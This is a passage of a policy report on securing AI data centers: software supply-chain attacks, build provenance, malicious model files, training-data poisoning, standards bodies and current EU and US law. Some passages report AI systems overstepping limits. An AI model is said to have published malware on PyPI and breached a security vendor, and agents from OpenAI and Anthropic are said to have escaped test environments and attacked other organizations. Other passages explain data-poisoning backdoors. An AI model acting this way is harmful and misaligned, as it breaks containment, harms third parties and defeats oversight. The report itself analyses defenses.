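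Attackers also compromise the tools that developers use to build software. LiteLLM is a Python library that passes requests to many companies' AI models, so it often handles the access keys for those models. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system installed automatically. Malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only 40 minutes, but the security firm CloudSEK estimated that about 2,500 organizations were exposed, possibly including Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. CloudSEK said that the figure needs independent verification.

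Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026. They first used a leaked master key, which nobody had revoked, to steal access tokens for the code-hosting service GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). According to Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026), they used stolen tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring a second person's approval therefore does little good if one attacker can act as both people.

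States also attack open-source packages. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon linked a surge in these attacks to a North Korean group. The attacker can also be an AI model. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI and compromised a security vendor, and that Anthropic blamed the model's biased reasoning and recklessness.

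### What lists and signatures prove

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. It is most useful after someone finds a flaw in one of them. When researchers reported a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j in 2021, some programs contained the library beneath as many as twelve layers of other components, and their owners had trouble finding it. But the list covers only the components its author knew about and chose to include.

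As with firmware, a digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. The attacker had spent more than two years earning the developers' trust and had become a maintainer, so the malicious releases came from someone authorized to sign them.

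A provenance record adds information about how a file was made, including its source code, the system that built it and the settings used. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), written by Google engineers, describes how the company turned provenance into enforceable rules. Google's production machines run a program only if several people have reviewed its code and an approved, hardened system has built it. That system must also produce a tamper-evident record that auditors can trace back to the source code. An assessor can check each of these conditions, so they are well suited to a specification.

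Google published a version of its rules in 2021 as Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which an industry foundation now runs. At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the software and signs the provenance record. If the installer checks that record, this helps against an impostor like the false torchtriton, which could not have had a record tracing it to PyTorch's own source code. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated, so that one build cannot alter files that another will use and no build can reach the platform's signing key.

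### A valid record for a malicious package

A May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries with millions of downloads a week, showed why the difference between the two levels matters. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group behind the first LiteLLM compromise.

The attacker began by proposing a seemingly harmless change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured test ran the proposal with the project's own permissions, which let the attacker put altered files into a cache that other builds shared. When the maintainers next prepared a release, their build system loaded those files. Code hidden in the files then read a temporary publishing token from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

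Each package in the TanStack attack had a valid provenance record naming the right project and build process. The record was accurate because TanStack's own system had run the build. SLSA (2026) argues that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack by isolating the cache, whereas npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but its argument is convincing because the Level 3 rules explicitly forbid this kind of cache tampering. Level 3 would not have fixed the misconfigured test, and it does not stop a maintainer from deliberately adding malicious code.

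Outside researchers noticed the attack on TanStack within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack's own monitoring missed it, and the project admitted that the attack might have lasted far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

By then the malware was spreading. It stole credentials from developers who installed it and used them to infect other packages those developers maintained, eventually more than 170, including some from the French AI company Mistral. It also reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company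 had to replace them. Malware signed with one of those certificates would have looked like genuine OpenAI software. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates or reached its models, customer data or production systems.

### Controls at the company's own door

OpenAI was already introducing package installer settings that reject any release younger than a set age. These settings would have kept the malware off the two employees' devices, which did not have them yet. A waiting period works because outsiders often catch malicious packages quickly. A one-week wait would have blocked the TanStack packages, the first malicious LiteLLM versions and the false torchtriton, but not the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. Waiting also delays security updates, so a company needs a fast, closely reviewed exception for urgent ones.

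| Attack | Way in | What might have stopped it at the source |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 2022 | Package with a copied name | Checking that the package came from PyTorch's own server |
| LiteLLM, first attack | Compromised scanner that installed itself automatically | Fixing the scanner to one checked version |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Cache shared between builds | Isolated builds |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked key | Revoking the key |

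A company with a weight enclave can go further and build its software from source code on machines it controls. SLSA points out that independent rebuilding protects users from a compromised build system, because the rebuilder does not use that system. If the company's build should be identical to the published one, any difference is also a warning. Rebuilding would help against another attack like the one on TanStack, but not against malicious source code.

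The SL5 draft allows only tested and signed code into weight enclaves. The company's signature shows that its staff approved a program, but the program may contain hundreds of outside packages that nobody there has read. Thiergart and colleagues devote most of their supply chain controls to hardware, and their March draft requires neither a list of software components nor build provenance. The draft could easily add both by requiring Level 3 builds for everything that enters an enclave and a component list that the company checks against newly reported flaws.

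### Models from other organizations

Some model file formats can hold code as well as weights. The best known is pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as someone opens the file. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes how an attacker can use this to steal data or take over the machine, and warns that scanning can miss such files. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, that connected to an attacker's computer when loaded. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way, and the site's scanner did not flag them.

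A fairly good solution is for a specification to allow only file formats such as safetensors, which hold just the weights, so opening a file runs no hidden program.

Checking whether the weights themselves are safe is much harder. In one demonstration that Chaudhuri and colleagues cite, researchers altered a popular model to spread a falsehood and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. A signature could have exposed the false name, but it would not reveal a backdoor that the real publisher had trained into the model or that came from the publisher's training data. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they will probably miss a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase. A cautious company would keep outside models out of weight enclaves and run them on confined machines elsewhere.

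Signing is more useful for a company's own models. Google is adopting signed records that tie each model to the account that trained it, so that an insider can't replace the weights unnoticed. Its signing tool can also sign every checkpoint, which would stop an attacker from interrupting a training run and making it resume from a corrupted copy. Google leaves checkpoint signing off by default because signing such large files can slow training. A specification for high-security sites should require it anyway, at least for checkpoints from which a run may resume.

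### Poisoned training data

Data is the hardest of the three to check because a training set is too large for anyone to read, whereas programmers can review a 50-line code change. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that developers often clean, copy and extend datasets without recording a new version. In 2024, Google's records showed where data came from but not whether anyone had tampered with it. Its engineers were still deciding whether to record only each dataset's location or to create a cryptographic record of every example. Recording every example costs more, but it would let a company that discovers a poisoned document find every model trained on it.

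The SL5 draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until it passes automated screening. The rule covers text, code, images, audio and video. Companies must apply stricter thresholds to riskier material, such as training data, and record which version of the detector screened each item so they can rescan it when detectors improve.

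The draft is less clear about human review. Its overview says that data stays in staging until it completes both automated screening and human review. But the control itself requires review only of data that the detector flags or cannot process, and lets the company check just a sample. Under the control, a poisoned document that fools the detector enters training without anyone looking at it.

Suppose a company screens a billion documents with a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand. Reviewing the million false alarms at a minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight people working for a year, which a leading AI company could afford. The missed documents are a bigger problem. If an attacker plants 1,000 poisoned documents and the detector catches 70 percent, 300 get through. In October 2025, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported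 that about 250 were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set.

Some poisoned data will probably get through, so a company also needs to test the trained model, although these tests can miss a rare trigger.

### Whether to require what nobody can do

The SL5 draft states that detectors "must resist adversarial bypass attacks", but it also acknowledges that today's best defenses cannot reliably do so. One objection is that a specification should contain only requirements that someone can meet. An assessor who applied this one literally would have to fail every facility. Waiving it would mean certifying a protection that does not exist, and might make the assessor readier to waive other requirements.

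Thiergart and colleagues reasonably reply that the specification should require isolation and research until detection improves. Leaving poisoning out of the specification would suggest that a facility could be secure without dealing with it. A research requirement also gives companies a reason to work on a problem they might otherwise leave to others.

Isolation works much better for code than for data. A company can run a suspicious program on a confined machine indefinitely, but training data eventually has to leave the staging area, and after that isolation gives no protection against poison that the detector missed.

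A better version would set pass-or-fail requirements for the controls companies can already implement, and would at first measure detection of poisoned data without a passing score. An assessor can check whether the staging area is physically separate, whether the company can trace each document to the models trained on it, and whether it keeps clean checkpoints from which to retrain. To measure detection, independent testers could hide a known number of poisoned documents in incoming data and report how many the company caught. The specification could add a passing score once the results showed what was achievable.

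Companies can also limit the harm a poisoned model could do. The SL5 draft warns that attackers may write code to fool AI models that review code. If such a model was trained on poisoned data, it might approve a malicious program that a person would have questioned. Until detection of poisoning is much better, no AI model should be the only reviewer of code that enters a weight enclave.

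## Who should write the specifications and how quickly

Many requirements for AI data centers still lack specific values, such as how strong the shielding on a rack should be or how many poisoned documents a detector has to catch. Whoever sets these values needs to know how foreign intelligence services work and have the trust of the companies that will build to them. The organizations that know the most about spies tend to be the least open, so no candidate is ideal.

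### The White House's request and what followed

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. It gave the lead jointly to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including its AI center, CAISI. It asked them to work with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centers, several of which RAND runs.

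The request appears in the part of the plan about data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. NIST cannot set the rules for those sites on its own. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency group that the Defense Department chairs, writes them. It tends to build on NIST's work, and its main instruction selects controls from SP 800-53. A NIST specification could therefore protect secret sites as well as commercial ones, but only if the committee adopted it.

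NIST took a year to publish its first result, Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which came out on July 27, 2026, after a workshop on July 22 and 23. Comments closed on September 25, and NIST does not appear to have published a revised version, or any requirements for data centers, since then. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as carrying out the plan's call. That description is generous, because Guo and Tomlinson claim only to lay the groundwork for later guidelines, and only for the computing environment.

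The SL5 Task Force was faster than NIST. Thiergart and colleagues published their draft controls in March 2026, a year after the group was founded and four months before NIST's threat analysis. Their job was easier because they didn't need an agency's approval to publish and could leave many questions open.

NIST has kept working on AI security, but mostly on other parts of it. In October, it joined two other agencies in publishing practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' controls. In November, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) set out a draft common vocabulary for attacks on AI models and the defenses against them, which later standards could use. The government has also switched to the term "super intelligence", so CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center.

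### Secret knowledge and public trust

Because so many state attacks stay secret, Gekker and colleagues want standards writers to use threat intelligence from government agencies and large companies, which see techniques that most researchers never encounter. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) have the best access to this intelligence and long experience with the defenses. ODNI publishes the construction rules for SCIFs, and the NSA writes specifications for shielding.

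But outsiders can't check a requirement whose justification is secret. In 2006, NIST published a standard for generating random numbers that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method from the NSA. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the method's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST advised against the method only in 2013, after leaked documents led to reports that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. The NSA may well give honest advice on AI data centers, but some companies and many foreign governments will remember this case. It also shows that publishing a draft isn't enough if the author doesn't act on what outsiders find.

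NIST is much more open than the intelligence agencies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than 6,500 people contributed ideas to its Cyber AI Profile. NIST also posts the comments it receives, as it did for a 2024 profile on secure software development, so readers can see which companies asked for which changes. Its weakness is limited experience with sites that must withstand a top-priority state operation.

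RAND and the SL5 Task Force fill part of that gap. The acknowledgments in the SL5 draft list 19 people, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA. Thiergart and colleagues note that they do not necessarily endorse the whole document. A former official can warn that a requirement is too weak, but cannot explain why in a public draft if the reason is secret.

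Nonprofits that write specifications also lack an official mandate. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small circle of little-known nonprofits to test their models. These critics would probably object if such groups also wrote the specifications.

Industry bodies know the equipment and the buildings. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) publishes one standard for data center construction, including power, cooling and physical security, and another for supply chain security, which requires companies to trace components and assess suppliers. NIST's draft leaves out these subjects. But *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, an article promoting TIA's own work, claims "measurable returns" for companies without giving any measurements,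 and does not say which class of attacker the standards would stop. TIA's members would also have to pay for any strict control they agreed to.

Some companies would prefer to set their own rules. In September 2026, technology executives signed the nonbinding White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies that develop the most advanced models promise layered internal controls, regular stress tests and outside evaluators (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an accord can't replace a specification, because two companies could both keep the promise with very different controls.

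CISA is another candidate. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to put CISA in charge of protecting the whole AI sector, including data centers and AI hardware. CISA knows how to warn companies about attacks in progress, but the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, already has a large role in AI policy. Giving CISA the lead now could lead to months of argument between departments.

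### Why an international standard would come later

Many new data centers will be outside the United States, and their hosts may not want to follow an American specification. An international standard would have more authority with them. CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards organizations, have national members from 34 countries, all of which can comment on a draft.

The same breadth makes these organizations poor places to discuss secret attack methods. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) include the national standards bodies of China and Russia, so a committee specifying defenses against the most capable states could include experts from those states.

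International standards are also slow. ISO puts the usual time from first proposal to publication at about three years. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems that the European Commission requested, was due to go out for national comment by August 27, 2025, but went out on May 7, 2026, more than eight months late. Its listed publication date is January 2027. The draft covers attacks such as poisoned data and manipulated inputs in high-risk AI systems and leaves ordinary infrastructure security to other standards, so a data center operator would find little in it about walls, management controllers or outgoing bandwidth.

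A standards organization can move faster if it starts from a finished text. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems in April 2025, about three months after the British government released the code of practice they were based on. The SL5 draft or a future NIST overlay could serve as a similar starting text.

| Candidate | Relevant expertise | Secret threat information | Openness | Legitimacy |
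|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, with CAISI | Catalogs of controls; computing | Through other agencies | High | High in the US |
| NSA, ODNI, Defense Department and the Committee on National Security Systems | State attackers; secure buildings | Direct | Low | High for secret systems, lower abroad |
| SL5 Task Force and RAND | AI companies' systems; state attackers | Through advisers and government work | Medium | No official mandate |
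| Industry bodies | Equipment, buildings and audits | Little | Mostly for members | High among suppliers |
| ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI | General security and product standards | Little | Through members | High across borders |

### Sharing the work

None of these candidates is strong in every respect, so it makes sense for them to write the specifications jointly, with NIST as the editor. IAPS similarly proposes that NIST's Computer Security Division write the standard with CAISI, the defense and homeland security departments, the NSA's AI center and industry.

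The arrangement has a good precedent in SP 800-53, which NIST has developed since 2009 with the Defense Department, the intelligence community and the Committee on National Security Systems. Intelligence officials can tell the editors that a proposed limit is too weak without explaining how they know. To avoid another Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST should adopt such advice only when it makes a requirement stricter or when outside experts can test the result.

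NIST's July workshop already brought most of the likely partners together. An ODNI official gave opening remarks, Defense Department staff chaired several sessions, and RAND and the SL5 Task Force presented proposals. Luis Cosio of the task force presented "AI705", an overlay that adapts the SCIF building rules to AI data centers. The agenda does not show whether anyone agreed on who would write which specifications.

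### How long comparable documents took

The closest comparison is NIST's overlay for supercomputers, which NIST developed in the same two steps that it plans for AI data centers. It published a draft threat analysis in February 2023. Its draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025) followed 27 months later, and NIST then extended the comment period to August. If the AI work takes as long, operators will see a draft overlay in October 2028, the year the SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5. NIST may be quicker because it can reuse much of the earlier overlay.

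NIST can also work much faster. On April 29, 2024, it released a draft that added practices for generative AI to its existing guide to secure software development. It accepted comments for about five weeks, until June 2 (NIST, 2024), and published the final text in late July. President Biden's executive order on AI had set a 270-day deadline for the work. NIST has a strong base text for AI data centers too, but no fixed deadline.

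| Document | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, fifth revision | First public draft to final text | 37 months |
| NIST's supercomputer overlay | Draft threat analysis to draft overlay | 27 months |
| SL5 draft | Founding of the task force to first version | 12 months |
| NIST's software practices for generative AI | Draft to final text | 3 months |
| October 2026 practices for AI agent incidents | Anthropic's first report of incidents to publication | About 3 months |

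The periods are not strictly comparable, because some end with a draft and others with a final text. Still, the documents that took three months were short additions to existing guidance, and one was a list of voluntary practices. A full specification for buildings, chips, networks and staff would take longer, even with a deadline.

### Faster routes

Publishing the specifications in parts can shorten the wait. For example, NIST could release a short overlay for management networks and checkpoint storage before settling the rules for cooling systems. NIST already lets federal agencies use the concepts in its drafts before it has finished the companion documents. A government buyer could put such a draft into a contract, as long as the contract named the exact version.

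Joint guidance from several agencies is another quick way to produce specifications. NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices in October, after a summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments and attacked real organizations. The agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details, and labeled the document version 1.0. Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing test environments. This suggests that three agencies can agree on useful text within months when events force them to.

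Emergency directives are faster still. In December 2020, on the day the SolarWinds supply chain attack became public, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software by noon the next day. This kind of order suits a single urgent action, such as replacing the firmware in a vulnerable management controller, but would be a poor way to set security requirements for a building. CISA's directives also do not bind private AI companies.

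### What an expert ranking says about priorities

Gekker and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities*, from July 2026, gives some idea of how standards compare with other ways to improve AI security. The team interviewed five experts, after inviting 30, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then met for a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added projects and scored the importance of each. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts themselves. They combined the results in a formula:

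cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness in the published list. They had the eighth-highest raw score, but the team had moved one higher-scoring project to its other list. Security standards were not among the ten most important areas, where a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first.

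This is weak evidence for giving standards a low priority. The formula gives higher scores to projects that are easy and that few people are working on. An online hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, although its importance score was 8.75, compared with 32.5 for standards. Adjusting for effort and existing work divided the importance score by about 60 for standards, but by less than 4 for the hub.

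A single vote could also change the importance ranking. The researchers converted a 4 on the five-point scale to 10 points and a 5 to 100. If one of the 14 participants had given standards a 5 instead of a 4, the average would have risen by at least 6.4 points, enough to move standards into sixth place. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on individual judgments because their groups were small, and that recruiting through professional networks may have biased the sample.

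Some of the authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Three of the twelve work for Irregular, including two co-founders who own shares in it. They disclose that several recommendations, including more security standards, could expand the market for Irregular's services, and that its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND told its independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. The middling result for standards does not suggest that Irregular was trying to promote them. Specifications of top-tier security testing came second, and that result deserves more caution because such testing is much closer to Irregular's business.

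### Speed against consensus

The strongest reason to write the specifications quickly is that companies are already building data centers. IAPS reports that US data center operators increased their spending on physical assets by 40 percent from 2022 to 2024. Any data center built before the specifications for them exist may need expensive changes later.

AI may also improve faster than the people who wrote earlier standards had to expect. Thiergart and colleagues point out that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI may be only a year or two from building its own successors. If automation doubled the pace of progress, the 27 months that the supercomputer overlay took would bring as much progress as four and a half years do now. The forecasts come from companies with an interest in sounding optimistic, and the doubling is only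 an example. Even a smaller speed-up would make a slow drafting process riskier, because models could become valuable enough to be top-priority targets for theft before anyone had finished the rules for protecting them.

Supporters of a slower process worry first about untested rules. After criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued detailed cybersecurity rules for pipelines within about ten weeks. Pipeline companies objected that many of the rules did not suit industrial equipment, and a year later the TSA replaced them with rules that set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. Acting quickly did some good, because companies began work a year earlier than they otherwise might have, but some of that work went into meeting requirements that were later replaced. The SL5 draft has already had a similar problem,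 with conflicting rules on who may enter a red zone unescorted.

A hurried author may also rely too heavily on companies with products to sell. The people thanked in the SL5 draft include the heads of ZeroRISC, which sells root-of-trust technology, and Tinfoil, which sells AI services based on confidential computing. Both companies would benefit if specifications required more of what they sell. At NIST's workshop, company employees gave ten of the 19 talks, not counting keynotes and opening remarks, although all five speakers in the session on standards came from NIST, RAND or the SL5 Task Force. The companies' expertise is hard to replace, and a longer process would not keep them out, since large suppliers can afford to comment on every draft.

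It is better to guard against vendor influence in the text of the specifications. Gekker and colleagues want requirements to specify measurable properties, such as how quickly a monitoring system detects an intrusion and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppliers find it harder to exclude competitors through such requirements than through ones that name a technology. NIST also asks patent holders to disclose any patent needed to meet its guidance and to promise to license it on reasonable terms.

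Lock-in is the most serious objection, because the rules operators need soonest are also the hardest to reverse. NIST can correct a wrong waiting period for software packages in the next version, but if it chooses the wrong shielding for a server hall, operators may have to live with the mistake for decades.

Specification writers can reduce this risk by treating rules for software and accounts differently from rules for buildings. For software and accounts, they could publish interim requirements within months, each with an expiry date that forces a review. For buildings, they should start from rules the government has used for years, such as those for SCIFs, and change only what AI equipment makes necessary. Where they are still unsure, they could require operators to make stronger protection possible later, for instance by leaving enough space and floor strength for shielded racks. NIST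 could assemble a first version of both sets of rules from the SL5 draft and its own supercomputer overlay, and ask the NSA and ODNI to check the numbers before operators order the steel.

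## What the law requires today

Few laws, regulations or contracts require AI data centers to meet a security specification. New America, a Washington think tank, found in 2025 that governments mostly treated these sites as ordinary data centers and had no separate cybersecurity requirements for them. The European Union and California have since placed duties on developers of the most advanced models that cover the model weights and, in Europe, the infrastructure around them.

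### Europe's duty of "adequate" protection

The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Any company that offers such a model in the EU must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, even if all the company's data centers are elsewhere. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reprints this duty.

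The Act does not define "adequate." *Recital 115*, the European Commission's explanatory text, lists dangers to consider, including accidental leaks, cyberattacks and theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, partly through physical access controls. But it mentions no class of attacker, so an assessor cannot tell whether the law requires something like RAND's SL2 or SL5.

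The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) adds some detail to the legal requirements. Each company that signs must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the company expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. The goal needs to cover states only if the company expects attacks from them. Insiders and criminals are roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3.

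A developer of a leading model can hardly claim that no foreign intelligence service is interested in it. Yet Anthropic, which signed the code in 2025, does not intend its current safeguards to stop states that use chains of unknown software flaws. The Commission has not publicly said whether a Security Goal can leave out such attackers.

### What companies promise under the code

The code's list of measures is more exact than the Act. A company that signs has to:

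- keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights
- encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys in a Trusted Platform Module
- decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not retain them
- check at least every six months which people and programs have access
- run background checks on staff who could read or change the weights
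- check training data for signs of tampering

An assessor could verify most of these, but companies must use confidential computing and outside security reviews only "as appropriate". They can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The list doesn't require checks on hardware suppliers, so a company could comply and still install a tampered server. It also doesn't require protection against emanations or include anything specific to management controllers.

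Samwald and colleagues also exempt any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would have little reason to steal a model worse than a free one, but less sense for sabotage, because customers may still depend on an older model that an attacker could alter.

Before releasing a model, a company must explain to the Commission's AI Office how its measures meet its Security Goal and how far they align with international standards or other guidance. The code cites RAND's 2024 report on model weights as an example of such guidance, but does not require companies to reach any particular security level in the report. If a company's model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights, the company must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the breach.

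Signing does not prove compliance with the Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show by other means that its protection is adequate.

### The Commission's first questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical talks and will use these powers if talks are not enough. Employees can also report violations through a secure channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Their reports may help reveal failures that outsiders cannot see.

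The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and hear its side before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A regulation on how the Commission tests models and runs these cases took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

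The Commission first used its powers around the start of September, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the questions covered physical safeguards and preventing theft by people or by other AI systems. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies were questioned, but Nemko Digital explains that this figure refers to a separate set of requests about copyright. The security questions went to a smaller group, which the Commission has not named.

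In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents left test environments and broke into other organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. As of December 6, the Commission had not opened either investigation, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

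The cases would concern escaped agents rather than spies breaking in, but the scope of the AI Act's research exemption matters for both. Some legal experts doubt that the Act covers incidents during internal testing, though people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. A broad exemption might also cover a model still in training, when a thief could gain the most. Against that reading, the recital calls for protection along the "entire model lifecycle", where appropriate. The code also covers unreleased weights, but it is voluntary.

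### What the rules for products and data centers leave out

The CEN-CENELEC draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, will do little to settle what "adequate" means, because it supports a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. It includes tests for resistance to poisoned data, but lets a company use another measure if a technique is not reasonably attainable and the company can justify the choice. Companies that follow such a standard are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, which has not yet happened for this draft. The high-risk rules are not yet in force either. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments delayed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

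The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including servers, network switches and the firmware inside them. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The remaining duties start on December 11, 2027, when manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, provide security updates and keep a list of software components. These duties should help secure the firmware in management controllers.

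The act does not require a manufacturer to prove that nobody altered a particular chip at the factory or in transit. It may not apply to accelerators that a company designs and uses only in its own data centers, because the company never puts them on the market. Neither the act nor prEN 18282 covers the building, the guards, staff vetting or the number of people who can copy a model.

Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, comes closer because it requires companies that provide cloud or data center services to manage security risks, including physical ones. However, its explanatory text excludes data centers that a company runs for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own data center may therefore have fewer duties under NIS2 than a company that rents out data center space.

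### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties."

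The law requires developers to describe their security controls but sets no minimum level of protection. A developer that said it would reach SL2 and did so would satisfy this part of the law, while one that promised SL4 and fell short could be fined. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. Developers may also redact details to protect their security or trade secrets, so readers often cannot judge how good the controls are.

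Theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53 only if it results in death or injury. The developer then has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for research, the developer would probably not have to report the theft under SB 53, but would under the European code. California's legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to report any confirmed theft of weights, in confidence if necessary.

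New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Like California's law, it does not set a security level.

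### Defense contracts and White House orders

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 is the federal law closest to a security specification for AI. It requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. The framework must address insiders, tampering, poisoned data, counterfeit parts and theft, and give priority to the most capable systems. It would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

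Congress wanted the framework to build on existing documents such as NIST's, and asked for a progress report by June 16, 2026. Contractors don't have to follow the framework until the department adds it to its procurement rules. Even then, it would apply to a developer through its government work, and the developer might keep its next, unreleased model outside the contract.

The department could attach the framework to its existing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which sets three levels for contractors that hold sensitive government information. The highest level draws on NIST requirements against advanced persistent threats, skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time and often work for states. The department plans to start requiring this level more widely in November 2027. CMMC is designed to protect the government's information, so it protects a contractor's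 own model weights only if they are on the same systems.

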